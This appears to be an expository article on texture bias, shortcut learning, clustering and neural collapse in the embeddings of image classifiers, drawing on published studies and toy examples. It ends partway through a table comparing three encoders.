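# Texture bias and shortcut learning in image classifiers whose embeddings cluster by object category

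## Embeddings, clusters and visual cues

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one name from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "hummingbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than hand-written rules. Texture bias is the tendency of such a network to rely more on an object's surface pattern, such as its fur or skin, than on its shape. Shortcut learning is the wider phenomenon in which a network learns a rule that gives right answers on pictures like its training pictures but wrong ones when circumstances change. Yet the same networks place pictures of one kind of object close together in their internal coordinates, often with related kinds nearby, as if they had learned the categories themselves.

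### From pixels to a class score

A photograph of a cow on grass, at 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, is a list x of 150,528 numbers. The encoder f, the first and by far the larger part of the network, turns x into a shorter list, the embedding h = f(x). In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that passes small filters across the image, layer after layer), the embedding has 2,048 entries. Earlier layers also produce vectors, but "embedding" on its own means the one in the last layer before the class scores.

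A final linear layer, the readout, computes the class scores z = Wh + b from the embedding h, where W has one row of weights per class and b has one constant per class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) write the score of class k as the sum of each embedding entry times its weight for that class, plus the class's constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the encoder and readout together until the correct class usually scores highest.

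The predicted class depends only on differences between scores. Cow scores higher than camel when (w_cow − w_camel)·h + (b_cow − b_camel) is positive, so a change in h at right angles to w_cow − w_camel does not affect the difference between their scores. ImageNet, the collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs used in most of the experiments, has 1,000 classes, and the differences between the 1,000 rows of weights span at most 999 dimensions. The embedding of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 dimensions, so it can move in at least 1,049 independent directions without changing any prediction. Distances in the embedding space give those directions the same weight as any others.

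### Measuring and drawing clusters

A class cluster is a region of the embedding space that contains mostly images of one class. The space has a semantic arrangement if clusters of related classes also lie near each other, such as dog breeds near wolves. A network could have class clusters without a semantic arrangement, so each needs its own measurement.

The most direct way to check for clusters is to find each image's nearest neighbours in the embedding space and count how many share its label. This doesn't measure how wide the gaps between clusters are. Another method, k-means, groups the images without using their labels. It places k centres, assigns every image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The labels are then used to calculate purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class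 in their group. The researcher chooses k, and purity tends to rise with it, reaching 100% when every image has its own group. K-means also favours compact groups, so it may split a long, thin class in two.

The natural measure of semantic arrangement is the distance between class means, the average embeddings of the classes. But this distance ignores the spread within each class, so two classes with distant means can still overlap. The silhouette score accounts for spread. For each point, it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means tight clusters far apart, and a value near 0 means hardly any separation.

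Most readers see clusters in coloured scatter plots, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP, which reduce thousands of dimensions to two. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) describe how t-SNE works in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For every pair of points i and j, the algorithm computes an affinity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ is a neighbourhood width chosen separately for each point i. It divides each affinity by the sum of the affinities from i to all other points, which gives a table of probabilities that j is a neighbour of i. It then moves the points on the page until a similar table, computed from the page distances, matches the first as closely as possible.

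Because of this division, adding the same constant C to every squared distance does not change the t-SNE map. Every affinity from point i shrinks by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ²), which then cancels. Suppose two clusters have distance 1 between members of the same cluster and distance 3 between members of different clusters, for a silhouette score of about 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns these into roughly 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to about 0.04, although the map stays the same. Bergam and colleagues prove the general statement and construct such an "impostor" for a real dataset of single-cell measurements. Nearest-neighbour counts would not detect the impostor, since the order of the distances is unchanged. Nor would the best k-means split, since the constant adds the same total to every split into k groups. Detecting it requires a measure that uses the sizes of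 the distances, such as the silhouette score.

Small changes in the distances between points can also produce very different t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, altered the squared distances by about one per cent, and obtained strikingly different maps, some with crisp clusters. They also found that t-SNE often places distant outliers in the nearest group of points. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) proves that when all the distances are exactly equal, the ideal map puts every point in the same place. Running the algorithm several times is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable map. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the map is extremely stable and fits noise.

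The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) reports a proof that t-SNE keeps well-separated clusters apart. When points are coloured by labels that the algorithm never received, and the colours match the clusters, the neighbour relations in the embedding almost certainly carry class information. The distances between clusters are less reliable. t-SNE constrains distant pairs only weakly, and *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) adds that, in both t-SNE and UMAP, neither the relative positions nor the sizes of clusters necessarily reflect the original space. Analysts still read them as if they did, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025). A plot that places dogs next to wolves is therefore only weak evidence that the embedding arranges categories by meaning, until someone measures the distances in the full space.

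### What counts as a cue

A cue is a property of the image that carries information about the class. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) uses "cue" for properties of the object and "feature" for what a network has learned. In a photograph of a cow, the cues include colour, the background, the texture of the hide, global shape (the overall outline and the layout of the parts) and local shape (the contours of single parts, such as a horn or an ear).

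Visual cues such as shape and texture mostly indicate the same category in images like those used for training, so researchers make images in which the cues conflict. The best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, and a standard ResNet-50 labels it an elephant.

Researchers disagree about where texture ends and local shape begins. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere in it. Under this definition, a single bottle is not a texture but a wall of bottles is, even though each bottle in it has an outline. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) makes the same point with cobblestones, which are small shapes and also the texture of a larger one. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead define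 texture as repetitive pattern, fine surface detail and rapid local variation, and count the contours of parts as shape. They object that the "texture" in images like the cat-elephant one still contained contours and pieces of silhouettes.

Other papers abandon or redraw the distinction between texture and shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that takes evidence from patches of at most 33 by 33 pixels and ignores where the patches lie. Hide, horn tips and eyes all count as "local features" in that paper. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) argues for replacing texture and shape with local and global, because a local feature can be a texture or a shape. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021) combines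 the two distinctions, dividing visual concepts into local textures, global textures, local shapes and global shapes.

The difference in terminology affects how results are interpreted. Burgert and colleagues suppress local shape by cutting a 224-pixel image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the tiles. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the biggest patch in Brendel and Bethge's classifier. Shuffling preserves contours within each tile but breaks their continuation across tiles. A network that fails on shuffled tiles therefore depends on "local shape" in Burgert and colleagues' terms, but on something beyond "local features" in Brendel and Bethge's. Results also depend on how suppression is measured. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compared texture and shape suppression at equal estimated loss of category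 structure, and found convolutional networks more sensitive to the loss of texture.

### Shortcuts and spurious cues

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on ordinary images but fails when the cue it uses is separated from the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition and illustrates it with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same pattern. When the experimenters removed the link between position and object, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of appearance.

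At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on images of the same kind can tell these rules apart. People decide which rule is the intended one, and the training data do not contain that decision. Geirhos and colleagues warn in particular against the "same strategy assumption", their term for inferring that a network must use shape as people do because it names objects as well as they do.

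A spurious cue correlates with the class in the training data but does not belong to the object. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious, however strong it is, if it links the target to input features not designated as relevant to the task. Such a correlation can come from the world, as when waterbirds appear against water because they live near it, or from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Which features are spurious depends on the task. If the task is to sort birds by the habitat in the picture, the background is relevant and the bird's own characteristics are spurious.

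The survey defines a shortcut as a model's use of a spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their failures, so their definition also covers some rules that rely on real features of the object. Elephant skin, for example, is a real feature of elephants, but a rule that uses only skin texture is still a shortcut because it fails on an image of a cat with elephant skin.

Usage of the word "spurious" also varies. Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature "correlated" when it often appears with a class but does not imply it, "spurious" only once the classifier has learned to associate it with the class, and "harmful" when it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class. Their example is a bird feeder with no bird at it, which ImageNet classifiers label as a hummingbird. A network can therefore respond to a spurious cue and still recognise the real object.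 People use context too, and seeing grass may reasonably make them slightly more confident that they are looking at a cow.

### Grouping, decoding and deciding

Three questions about the cow photograph are easy to confuse. Which features does the network use to group it with other pictures? What could someone recover from its embedding? What would have to change for the network to classify it as something other than a cow?

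A toy network shows how much the answers can differ. Its embedding has two entries, g, which is 1 when the image contains grass, and s, which is 1 when it contains a cow's outline. The readout gives cow a score of 2g + 0.5s and camel a constant score of 1.

| Picture | g | s | Cow score | Camel score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | cow |
| Camel on sand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | camel |
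| Cow on a beach | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | camel |
| Empty meadow | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | cow |

With only ordinary images, cows on grass and camels on sand, every neighbour has the right label, cluster purity is 100%, and the silhouette score is 1. These clusters don't show whether the cows are grouped by grass or by outline, because the two always appear together in these images. Brendel and Bethge caution in a footnote that two images with similar internal representations may have no common feature that a person would recognise. The cow on the beach lies midway between the two clusters, at distance 1 from each, but the classifier still labels it a camel because the readout gives grass four times as much weight as outline.

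Researchers use linear decoding, or probing, to test whether a property can be recovered from an embedding. They freeze the encoder, collect embeddings of images with a known property, and train a new linear classifier to predict that property from h. If it succeeds on new images, the property is decodable. In the small network, the outline is decodable without error because s is above one half when the outline is a cow's. The images must include some cows off grass, because on ordinary images alone the probe could succeed by using g. A probe has the same form as the readout but its own weights, so its success shows that some readout could use the property, not that the existing one does.

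Probes need controls because a sufficiently flexible probe can extract anything that is computable from the input. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the standard controls. The main one is a comparison with the same probe trained on randomised labels, which shows how much the probe can learn by itself. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, since the property may be encoded non-linearly. Networks also encode properties that don't help with their task. In experiments on language tasks, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise and could not have been useful.

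Finding out which information affects the decision requires an intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or altering the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. The change can be made to the photograph, for example by moving a cow to a beach, or to the network's internal vectors. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, altered the internal vectors of a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. This type of network keeps one vector for each patch of the image and another, the CLS token, that gathers information for the answer. Halfway through the network, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping in the CLS token from an image with a different count did not change the answer. The swap changed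 the answer only in the final layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the vectors of the shapes themselves, but transplanting those vectors changed the answer. The experiment covers one network and very artificial pictures, but it is enough to show that neither decodability nor influence on the decision can be inferred from the other.

The same caution applies to a finding that texture or background determines the answer. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) describe a "latency problem", in which a network may contain usable shape information that other cues overshadow during classification. In the small network, s records the outline perfectly, but deleting it would not change the answer for any ordinary photograph.

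## What is seen in the embeddings of image classifiers

### Nearest neighbours and the first maps

Researchers noticed the clusters almost as soon as neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) took five test photographs and found the training photographs whose embeddings were closest to each by straight-line distance. The embeddings, each with 4,096 entries, came from their network, now usually called AlexNet. The neighbours show the same kind of object as the test photograph, often in another pose, so the match does not come from similar pixels in similar places. But five photographs from a test set of 150,000 are too few to show how often this happens. The network's first answer was wrong for 37.5% of test images, so many other photographs probably had neighbours that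 matched less well.

A year later, in *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) drew t-SNE maps of a network with nearly the same design. They used ImageNet photographs that the network had not seen in training, and took vectors from an early layer and from the second-to-last hidden layer, one step before the embedding. They coloured the points by broad groups from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, rather than by the 1,000 classes. A thousand colours are hard to read, and vectors so close to the output ought to separate the classes anyway. With the broader groups, they looked at whether indoor and outdoor pictures separated.

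In Donahue and colleagues' maps of a classifier's embeddings, pictures clustered by object category in the late layer but not in the early layer. Two older, hand-designed image descriptions, GIST and LLC, also produced clusters, but not by category. The late layer also separated indoor from outdoor pictures in SUN-397, a collection of scene photographs from outside the training data. Donahue and colleagues then trained a new linear classifier on the same layer, using 30 pictures per category from another collection, Caltech-101. It reached 86.9% accuracy, against 84.3% for the best earlier method. Information about object categories could therefore be decoded from the layer well beyond the task on which the network was trained.

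The training labels did not include "indoor" or "outdoor", so the map is more interesting than one that only reproduces the labels. But whether a picture was taken indoors is mostly a fact about the surroundings. The map would look the same whether the network responded to walls and sky or recognised objects such as sofas and zebras, which usually appear in only one of the two settings.

### Related classes in current networks

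The most thorough recent evidence for a semantic arrangement comes from Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They measured distances between ImageNet classes in ten classifiers, five of them vision transformers and five convolutional networks. Their distances are between rows of the readout, not between images. For classes i and j with weight rows w_i and w_j, the distance is

D_ij = 1 − (w_i · w_j) / (|w_i| |w_j|),

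which is 0 when the rows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues standardised each network's table of distances, averaged the ten tables and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

Each class has a row of weights, which is the direction in which an embedding has to move for that class's score to rise fastest. If the rows for two bird classes point in similar directions, most changes that raise one score will also raise the other. Comparing rows is a sensible way to compare classes, but the calculation uses no photographs, so it ignores the spread within each class. The distance between class means ignores this spread too.

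In the averaged table, the 15 nearest neighbours of "hen" are mainly other birds. "Holster" lies among weapons and "coral reef" among marine organisms. The order of the neighbours differs between networks, but the same broad groups appear in both convolutional networks and transformers.

Bersch and colleagues then compared this arrangement with several others:

- distances between class names in CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions
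- the number of steps between two classes in WordNet
- distances between actual photographs in DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels
- the rows of new linear classifiers, which they trained on top of DINOv2 and two other label-free networks.

The rankings of class pairs agreed only moderately with the original table. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the DINOv2 photographs and between 0.24 and 0.56 for the new linear classifiers, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. So the broad groups are common to networks that learned from ImageNet's labels, but the full ranking depends a good deal on the encoder and the method of measurement.

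Readout distances predict mistakes, which linguistic distances mostly fail to do. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 networks on 953,862 pictures, made by pasting cut-out objects onto 260 backgrounds whose original objects had been removed. They ranked the pictures by the readout distance between the pasted object's class and the class that the background came from. Accuracy was on average 14.5 percentage points lower at the far end of the ranking than at the near end, though the trend ran the other way on 76 of the 260 backgrounds. When they ranked the same pictures by CLIP's distances between class names, accuracy fell and then rose above its starting point. Ranking by WordNet steps or by distances between DINOv2 embeddings of photographs gave U-shaped curves. The decline also appeared with the new linear classifiers, so it does not depend on reusing the tested networks' own weights.

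Bersch and colleagues conclude that their table describes the visual differences that matter for telling ImageNet classes apart, which is narrower than describing what the classes mean. A bird is near other birds in the table because similar evidence counts toward each, but the table doesn't show what that evidence is.

### Strong clusters, weak arrangement

Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding*, found much less semantic order when they looked at image embeddings directly. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The "trees" superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Ordinary training penalises all wrong answers equally, whether a spoon is labelled a shark or a teaspoon. Perotti and colleagues expected such training to group the images of each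 class tightly without placing related classes near each other. When they tabulated the similarities between all the test images, with the classes in taxonomic order, they saw no structure except along the diagonal, where images are compared with others of the same class.

The silhouette score fell from 0.211 for the 100 classes to 0.083 for the 20 superclasses and 0.037 for two large groups. The score has to fall when distinct classes are merged, because most of the other images in a superclass then belong to a different class. If all 100 classes were equally far apart, with no semantic arrangement, a class score of 0.211 would mean that images of one class are on average 0.789 times as far from each other as from images of other classes. Taking the distance between classes as 1, each image would have 99 other images of its class at an average distance of 0.789 and 400 from the rest of its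 superclass at distance 1. The overall average would be about 0.958, giving a superclass score of 0.042, half the measured score. For two equal halves, the same calculation gives about 0.004, compared with the measured 0.037. This model is simplified, since real classes are never exactly equidistant, but it suggests that the network had a weak semantic arrangement.

Training can strengthen the semantic arrangement. When Perotti and colleagues built the taxonomy into the labels, the score for the two large groups rose to 0.311, while classification accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary network's (77.3% against 77.5%). A network can evidently classify CIFAR-100 images about equally well with or without a strong semantic arrangement.

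These results fit with the neighbourhoods that Bersch and colleagues found. A list of nearest neighbours depends only on the order of the distances, so the nearest classes to "hen" can all be birds even if they are only slightly nearer than the teapots. Rescaling a table to run from 0 to 1 also stretches whatever differences it contains. The two studies used different images, networks and measures, so they do not settle how strongly related classes group together on ImageNet. Overall, classes form clear clusters, and related classes are nearer to each other than chance would predict. The size of this effect varies with the network, and a list of neighbours tends to exaggerate it.

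### Comparison with human similarity judgements

Bersch and colleagues did not test whether their distances match what people find similar. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison for VGG-16, an older convolutional network that psychologists often use as a model of human vision.

Researchers compared people and a neural network on the same task, which was to choose the picture least like the other two in a set of three. For people, they used 4.7 million existing judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. For the network, they took embeddings of 24,102 pictures of the same objects and sampled 20 million sets of three. In each set, they found the pair with the largest dot product and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out. They then fitted a short list of non-negative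 numbers to each object or picture so that the lists predicted the choices as well as possible. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the dimensions are easier to interpret because most of the numbers in a list are close to zero. There were 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Mahner and colleagues compared the human and network similarities using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' tables of distances or similarities between the same images. RSA is a fallible measure of likeness. The correlation was 0.55, so a straight-line fit would account for about 30% of the variation in the human table (0.55 squared). They also checked whether a few well-matched dimensions produced the agreement. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to reach 95% of the explained variance, so the agreement is moderate but spread across many dimensions.

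Two raters looked at the highest-scoring pictures for each dimension and classed it as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, such as "food-related". The network also had semantic dimensions, but a much larger share of its dimensions than of the human ones were visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP. A separate check with a text-based measure of meaning gave similar results, so the raters' own habits are less likely to explain the difference.

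Some of the visual dimensions were simple shapes, including roundness, boxiness and tubes, so a preference for visual over semantic dimensions is not the same as texture bias. It also does not prove that people and networks recognise objects differently. The odd-one-out task encourages people to use everything they know about the objects, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that fast human recognition may also be largely visual.

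One network dimension that seemed to match the human dimension for "animal" was also strong for cages, mesh and some natural objects, and weak for some animals that scored high on the human dimension. Its strongest pictures did include many animals. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, and mesh may share some surface pattern with skin or fur, but the study does not establish which explanation is right. Two common checks, heatmaps of the image regions that drove the dimensions and artificial pictures that maximised them, had seemed to agree with the names that people gave the dimensions. Mahner and colleagues found the mismatch only when they looked for pictures that scored high on the network dimension and low on the human one, or the reverse.

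### From recognisable structure to acquired categories

People who look at such results often conclude that the network has learned the categories they recognise. López-Rubio defends a careful version of this conclusion in *Throwing light on black boxes*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. His evidence concerns single units, the individual number-producing elements of a network, rather than clusters. The networks are classifiers that name scenes and generators that produce pictures of them.

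1. Networks that learn only to name or to generate whole scenes, such as kitchens and bedrooms, develop units that respond strongly to one kind of object, such as beds, lamps or trees.
2. People recognise these kinds. The regions where a unit responds match the outlines that annotators have drawn around the objects, and other people, who see only those regions and get no list of names to choose from, pick the same name.
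3. Nobody gave the networks these kinds. The labels, where there are any, name only whole scenes, and the learning procedure contains nothing about beds or trees. The same design finds tables when it trains on kitchens and trees when it trains on parks.
4. The units affect what the network does. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off about 20 of the 512 units in a layer removes curtains and leaves other objects as common as before.
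5. Therefore the networks have acquired visual categories by themselves, and many such categories are present in the image data and not arbitrary human inventions.

López-Rubio defines a natural visual category as a class of possible visual stimuli whose associated concept is useful for human thinking. A unit's category is the set of stimuli that push its output above a threshold. He deliberately uses a thin notion of concept and sets aside whether the categories meet objective standards of correctness.

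The argument is strong against the views that a network is unreadable and that categories like "bed" need language or explicit teaching. It is weaker on exactly what the network has acquired. López-Rubio defines a unit's category as every possible stimulus that activates it, but the tests in the second premise use ordinary photographs. A unit that responds to the folds of a duvet would pass as a bed detector on bedroom pictures, but it would miss a bare bed frame and respond to a duvet hanging from a washing line. The "animal" dimension in VGG-16 is a measured example of this kind of mismatch, although it belongs to a whole layer rather than a single unit.

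The curtain experiment provides causal evidence that certain units control whether a generator draws curtains. But a classifier has to respond to curtains that are already in the picture, and the experiment does not test which properties of the curtains a classifier would use.

López-Rubio also holds that some visual categories depend on context, so that surrounding objects partly determine whether something belongs to them. Part of his evidence is that an image generator often fails to put a door in the sky. On this account, a network that responds partly to the grass around a cow may still have acquired a category. His conclusion is therefore compatible with shortcuts, and he does not claim that networks recognise the object itself.

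López-Rubio does not extend the argument to clusters. Most class clusters fail the third premise because people supplied the class labels. He finds nothing interesting in a cafeteria unit in a network trained on the label "cafeteria". Only groupings that the labels leave out could satisfy the premise, such as the nearness of one bird class to another or the split between indoor and outdoor scenes.

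The fourth premise has no obvious counterpart either. Switching off a unit changes the computation, but a cluster is a pattern across many images, and the classifier processes each image separately, without measuring its distance from the others. López-Rubio says that if all the units worked together to represent a category, the network "would still have found a category", so he does not object in principle to a category represented across a whole layer. But he relies on interventions to show that particular units are responsible, and mapping clusters does not involve intervening on any units.

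### What agreeing cues conceal

Even if the semantic arrangement is real and people have named its groups well, the network may not arrange classes by what makes them related. An encoder that registered only fur would place a wolf near a husky and far from a teapot. So would an encoder that registered only outline, or only whether the picture was taken outdoors. The relations between classes are no better than the clusters themselves for identifying which cue the network uses, because related animals tend to share a covering, a body plan and a habitat.

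Observation can narrow the possible explanations a little when categories share some cues but not others. A coral reef is not shaped like a fish, so it is probably near marine organisms partly because of water, colour or the reefs in the background of fish photographs. A holster may be near weapons because the two have similar shapes, or because photographs of holsters tend to contain guns. These explanations are guesses from a list of neighbours, and another cue could usually explain the same neighbours just as plausibly.

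Bersch and colleagues removed the object from 1,137 photographs and filled in the gap. Six representative networks still named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Across all 35 networks, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9% after the researchers shuffled the labels. Surroundings alone can therefore be enough for a network to place an image semantically close to the right class, at least judging by its answers.

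When Bersch and colleagues kept the object and replaced its background with black, white or random noise, accuracy fell by only about 12 to 16 percentage points, so the networks got most of their evidence for classifying complete photographs from the object rather than its surroundings. The test doesn't show whether they relied on texture or shape, because a wolf cut out of its forest still has both its fur and its outline.

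## Why class clusters form whichever cue is used

Class clusters are nearly a by-product of training a network to classify images. The theory that explains them applies equally whether the network relies on fur, outlines or grass. It also predicts that related classes will be no closer together than unrelated ones, so the grouping of related classes needs a separate explanation.

### Neural collapse

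A network that already labels every training image correctly can keep learning. The usual training objective, the cross-entropy loss, is −log p for each image, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This is never quite zero, so training continues to pull the correct score further ahead of the others. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the embeddings in this late stage. They found four tendencies, which they named neural collapse:

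1. The spread within each class shrinks towards zero, so all the training images of cows end up at nearly the same point, the cow mean.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and to equal angles from each other, as wide as equal angles can be. With C classes, the cosine of every angle is −1/(C − 1).
3. Each row of the readout comes to point from the centre towards the mean of its class.
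4. The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the embedding.

Two class means lie at opposite points, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two means is about −0.001, so they are almost at right angles.

The nearest-mean rule follows from the geometry. Let v be the embedding and m_k the mean of class k, both measured from the common centre. The squared distance between them is

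|v − m_k|² = |v|² − 2 m_k·v + |m_k|².

The term |v|² is the same for every class, and so is |m_k|², because all the means are equally far from the centre. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest m_k·v. The readout's rows are proportional to the m_k, and its constants shift the origin to the centre, so the same class also has the highest score. Papyan and colleagues prove that the third and fourth tendencies follow from the first two, both for a readout that minimises squared error and for the one that cross-entropy training approaches.

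Papyan and colleagues' evidence comes from 480 networks of three convolutional designs, trained on seven datasets that range from handwritten digits to ImageNet. The conditions favoured collapse, since every class had the same number of training images (600 for ImageNet), training ran for 300 or 350 passes through the data, and the researchers left out the common step of randomly altering images during training. Collapse is also a matter of degree. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), it starts before the network has fitted all its training images and continues gradually afterwards. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists the network's spare capacity, the loss and the optimisation method among the conditions that researchers have studied since. Papyan and colleagues tested no transformers, but *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized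 ResNets and Transformers* (2025) makes a theoretical claim that includes them.

A collapsed network labels a picture "cow" when its embedding lies nearest to the cow mean, so explaining the label by saying that the embedding lies among the cows only restates the decision. Papyan and colleagues found that the share of test images on which the classifier and this nearest-mean rule disagreed fell towards zero as training went on. The classifier and the rule can still agree on a wrong label. The three ImageNet networks in the study finished with test accuracies between 50% and 64%.

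The algebra holds for any embedding, including that of a picture unlike anything in the training set. If a fully collapsed network labels a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, the picture's embedding must be nearer to the elephant mean than to the cat mean. An experimenter can't tell from that position whether the skin or the outline determined it without already knowing which cue belongs to which class.

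### A theory without pictures

Most proofs of neural collapse use a simplified model with no encoder. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) explain in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that this model treats the embedding of each training image as a free variable that the optimiser can put anywhere, so the loss doesn't depend on the images.

The first tendency follows from holding the readout fixed and adding a small penalty on long embeddings, λ|h|². The loss plus the penalty is then a strictly convex function of the embedding h, so it has a single lowest point. This function depends on the image only through its label, so the same embedding is best for every image labelled "cow". Proving that the best arrangement is also symmetrical takes more work, but that proof also uses only the labels.

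A real encoder computes its embeddings from pixels, so it needs something in the images that separates the training classes, but the theory doesn't specify what. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and no camel does, an encoder that detects only grass can produce all four tendencies. The images of a class may not even need a common property. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment with random labels to support the view that collapse can happen whatever the images are like. Images given the same label at random have nothing else in common, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

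Memorised clusters would not extend to new pictures, so it matters whether researchers measure collapse on training or test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not occur on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Yang and colleagues cite other work that found collapse on test images and even on new classes. Since collapse comes in degrees, these findings may conflict less than they seem to. Perotti and colleagues measured a silhouette score for the classes of CIFAR-100 that was far below 1, the value at full collapse.

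### Where the semantic arrangement comes from

In a fully collapsed network, "hen" would be exactly as far from other birds as from "teapot". By the measure Bersch and colleagues used, the distance between every pair of ImageNet readout rows would be 1 + 1/999, or about 1.001. Their averaged table groups birds together, so the networks behind it must have stopped short of full collapse. Their finding that readout distances predict mistakes is further evidence of this, because under full collapse, as Papyan and colleagues note, no pair of classes is more prone to confusion than any other.

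The nearness of related classes must come from differences that collapse has not removed. Yang and colleagues studied these differences by training networks on labels chosen not to match the structure of the images. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and deer with truck, and trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the five merged labels. The network's embeddings collapsed into five clusters by the standard measures, but the two original classes remained apart within each cluster. The ten classes had separated early in training, before the five labels pulled the pairs together, and traces of that separation remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

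To find out how much of the original information was left, Yang and colleagues made a t-SNE map of each cluster, split it in two with k-means, and used the groups as new labels for a linear classifier. On test images, the classifier recovered the ten original classes with more than 93% accuracy, about what a ResNet-18 achieves when trained on all ten labels. The procedure used the number of original classes, and the researchers matched the groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest score, but that matching could not have created two clean groups inside each cluster.

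Related classes were harder to tell apart than arbitrary ones. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed with each other but separate from the buses, pickup trucks and trains in the same superclass. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When the researchers merged the same 100 classes at random, the classes inside each superclass separated much better.

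Yang and colleagues conclude that semantic similarity affects the fine structure of the embeddings and may be its basis. Similarity of appearance would explain the results just as well, since bicycles look like motorcycles and airplanes don't look like dogs. Their theorem doesn't involve semantic similarity. It replaces images with random points scattered around four centres, two for each of two labels. They prove that, under certain conditions on size and noise, a small network keeps each label's two centres apart in its hidden layer.

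The semantic arrangement is therefore probably left over from similarities between the pictures in the properties that the encoder registers. Yang and colleagues saw this fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and on how heavily training penalised large weights.

### Three encoders with the same clusters

A small example shows that ordinary images can completely hide which cue an encoder uses. Let t stand for texture and s for shape, each +1 for "elephant" and −1 for "cat". On ordinary images, t and s are equal. Three encoders map these numbers to two-entry embeddings: A gives (3t, s), B gives (3t, 0) and C gives (t, 3s). The conflict image has elephant skin and a cat's outline, so t = +1 and s = −1.

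| Encoder | Ordinary elephant | Ordinary cat | Conflict image | Distance to elephant mean | Distance to cat mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 | 6 |
| B | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| C | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (1, −3) | 6 | 2 |

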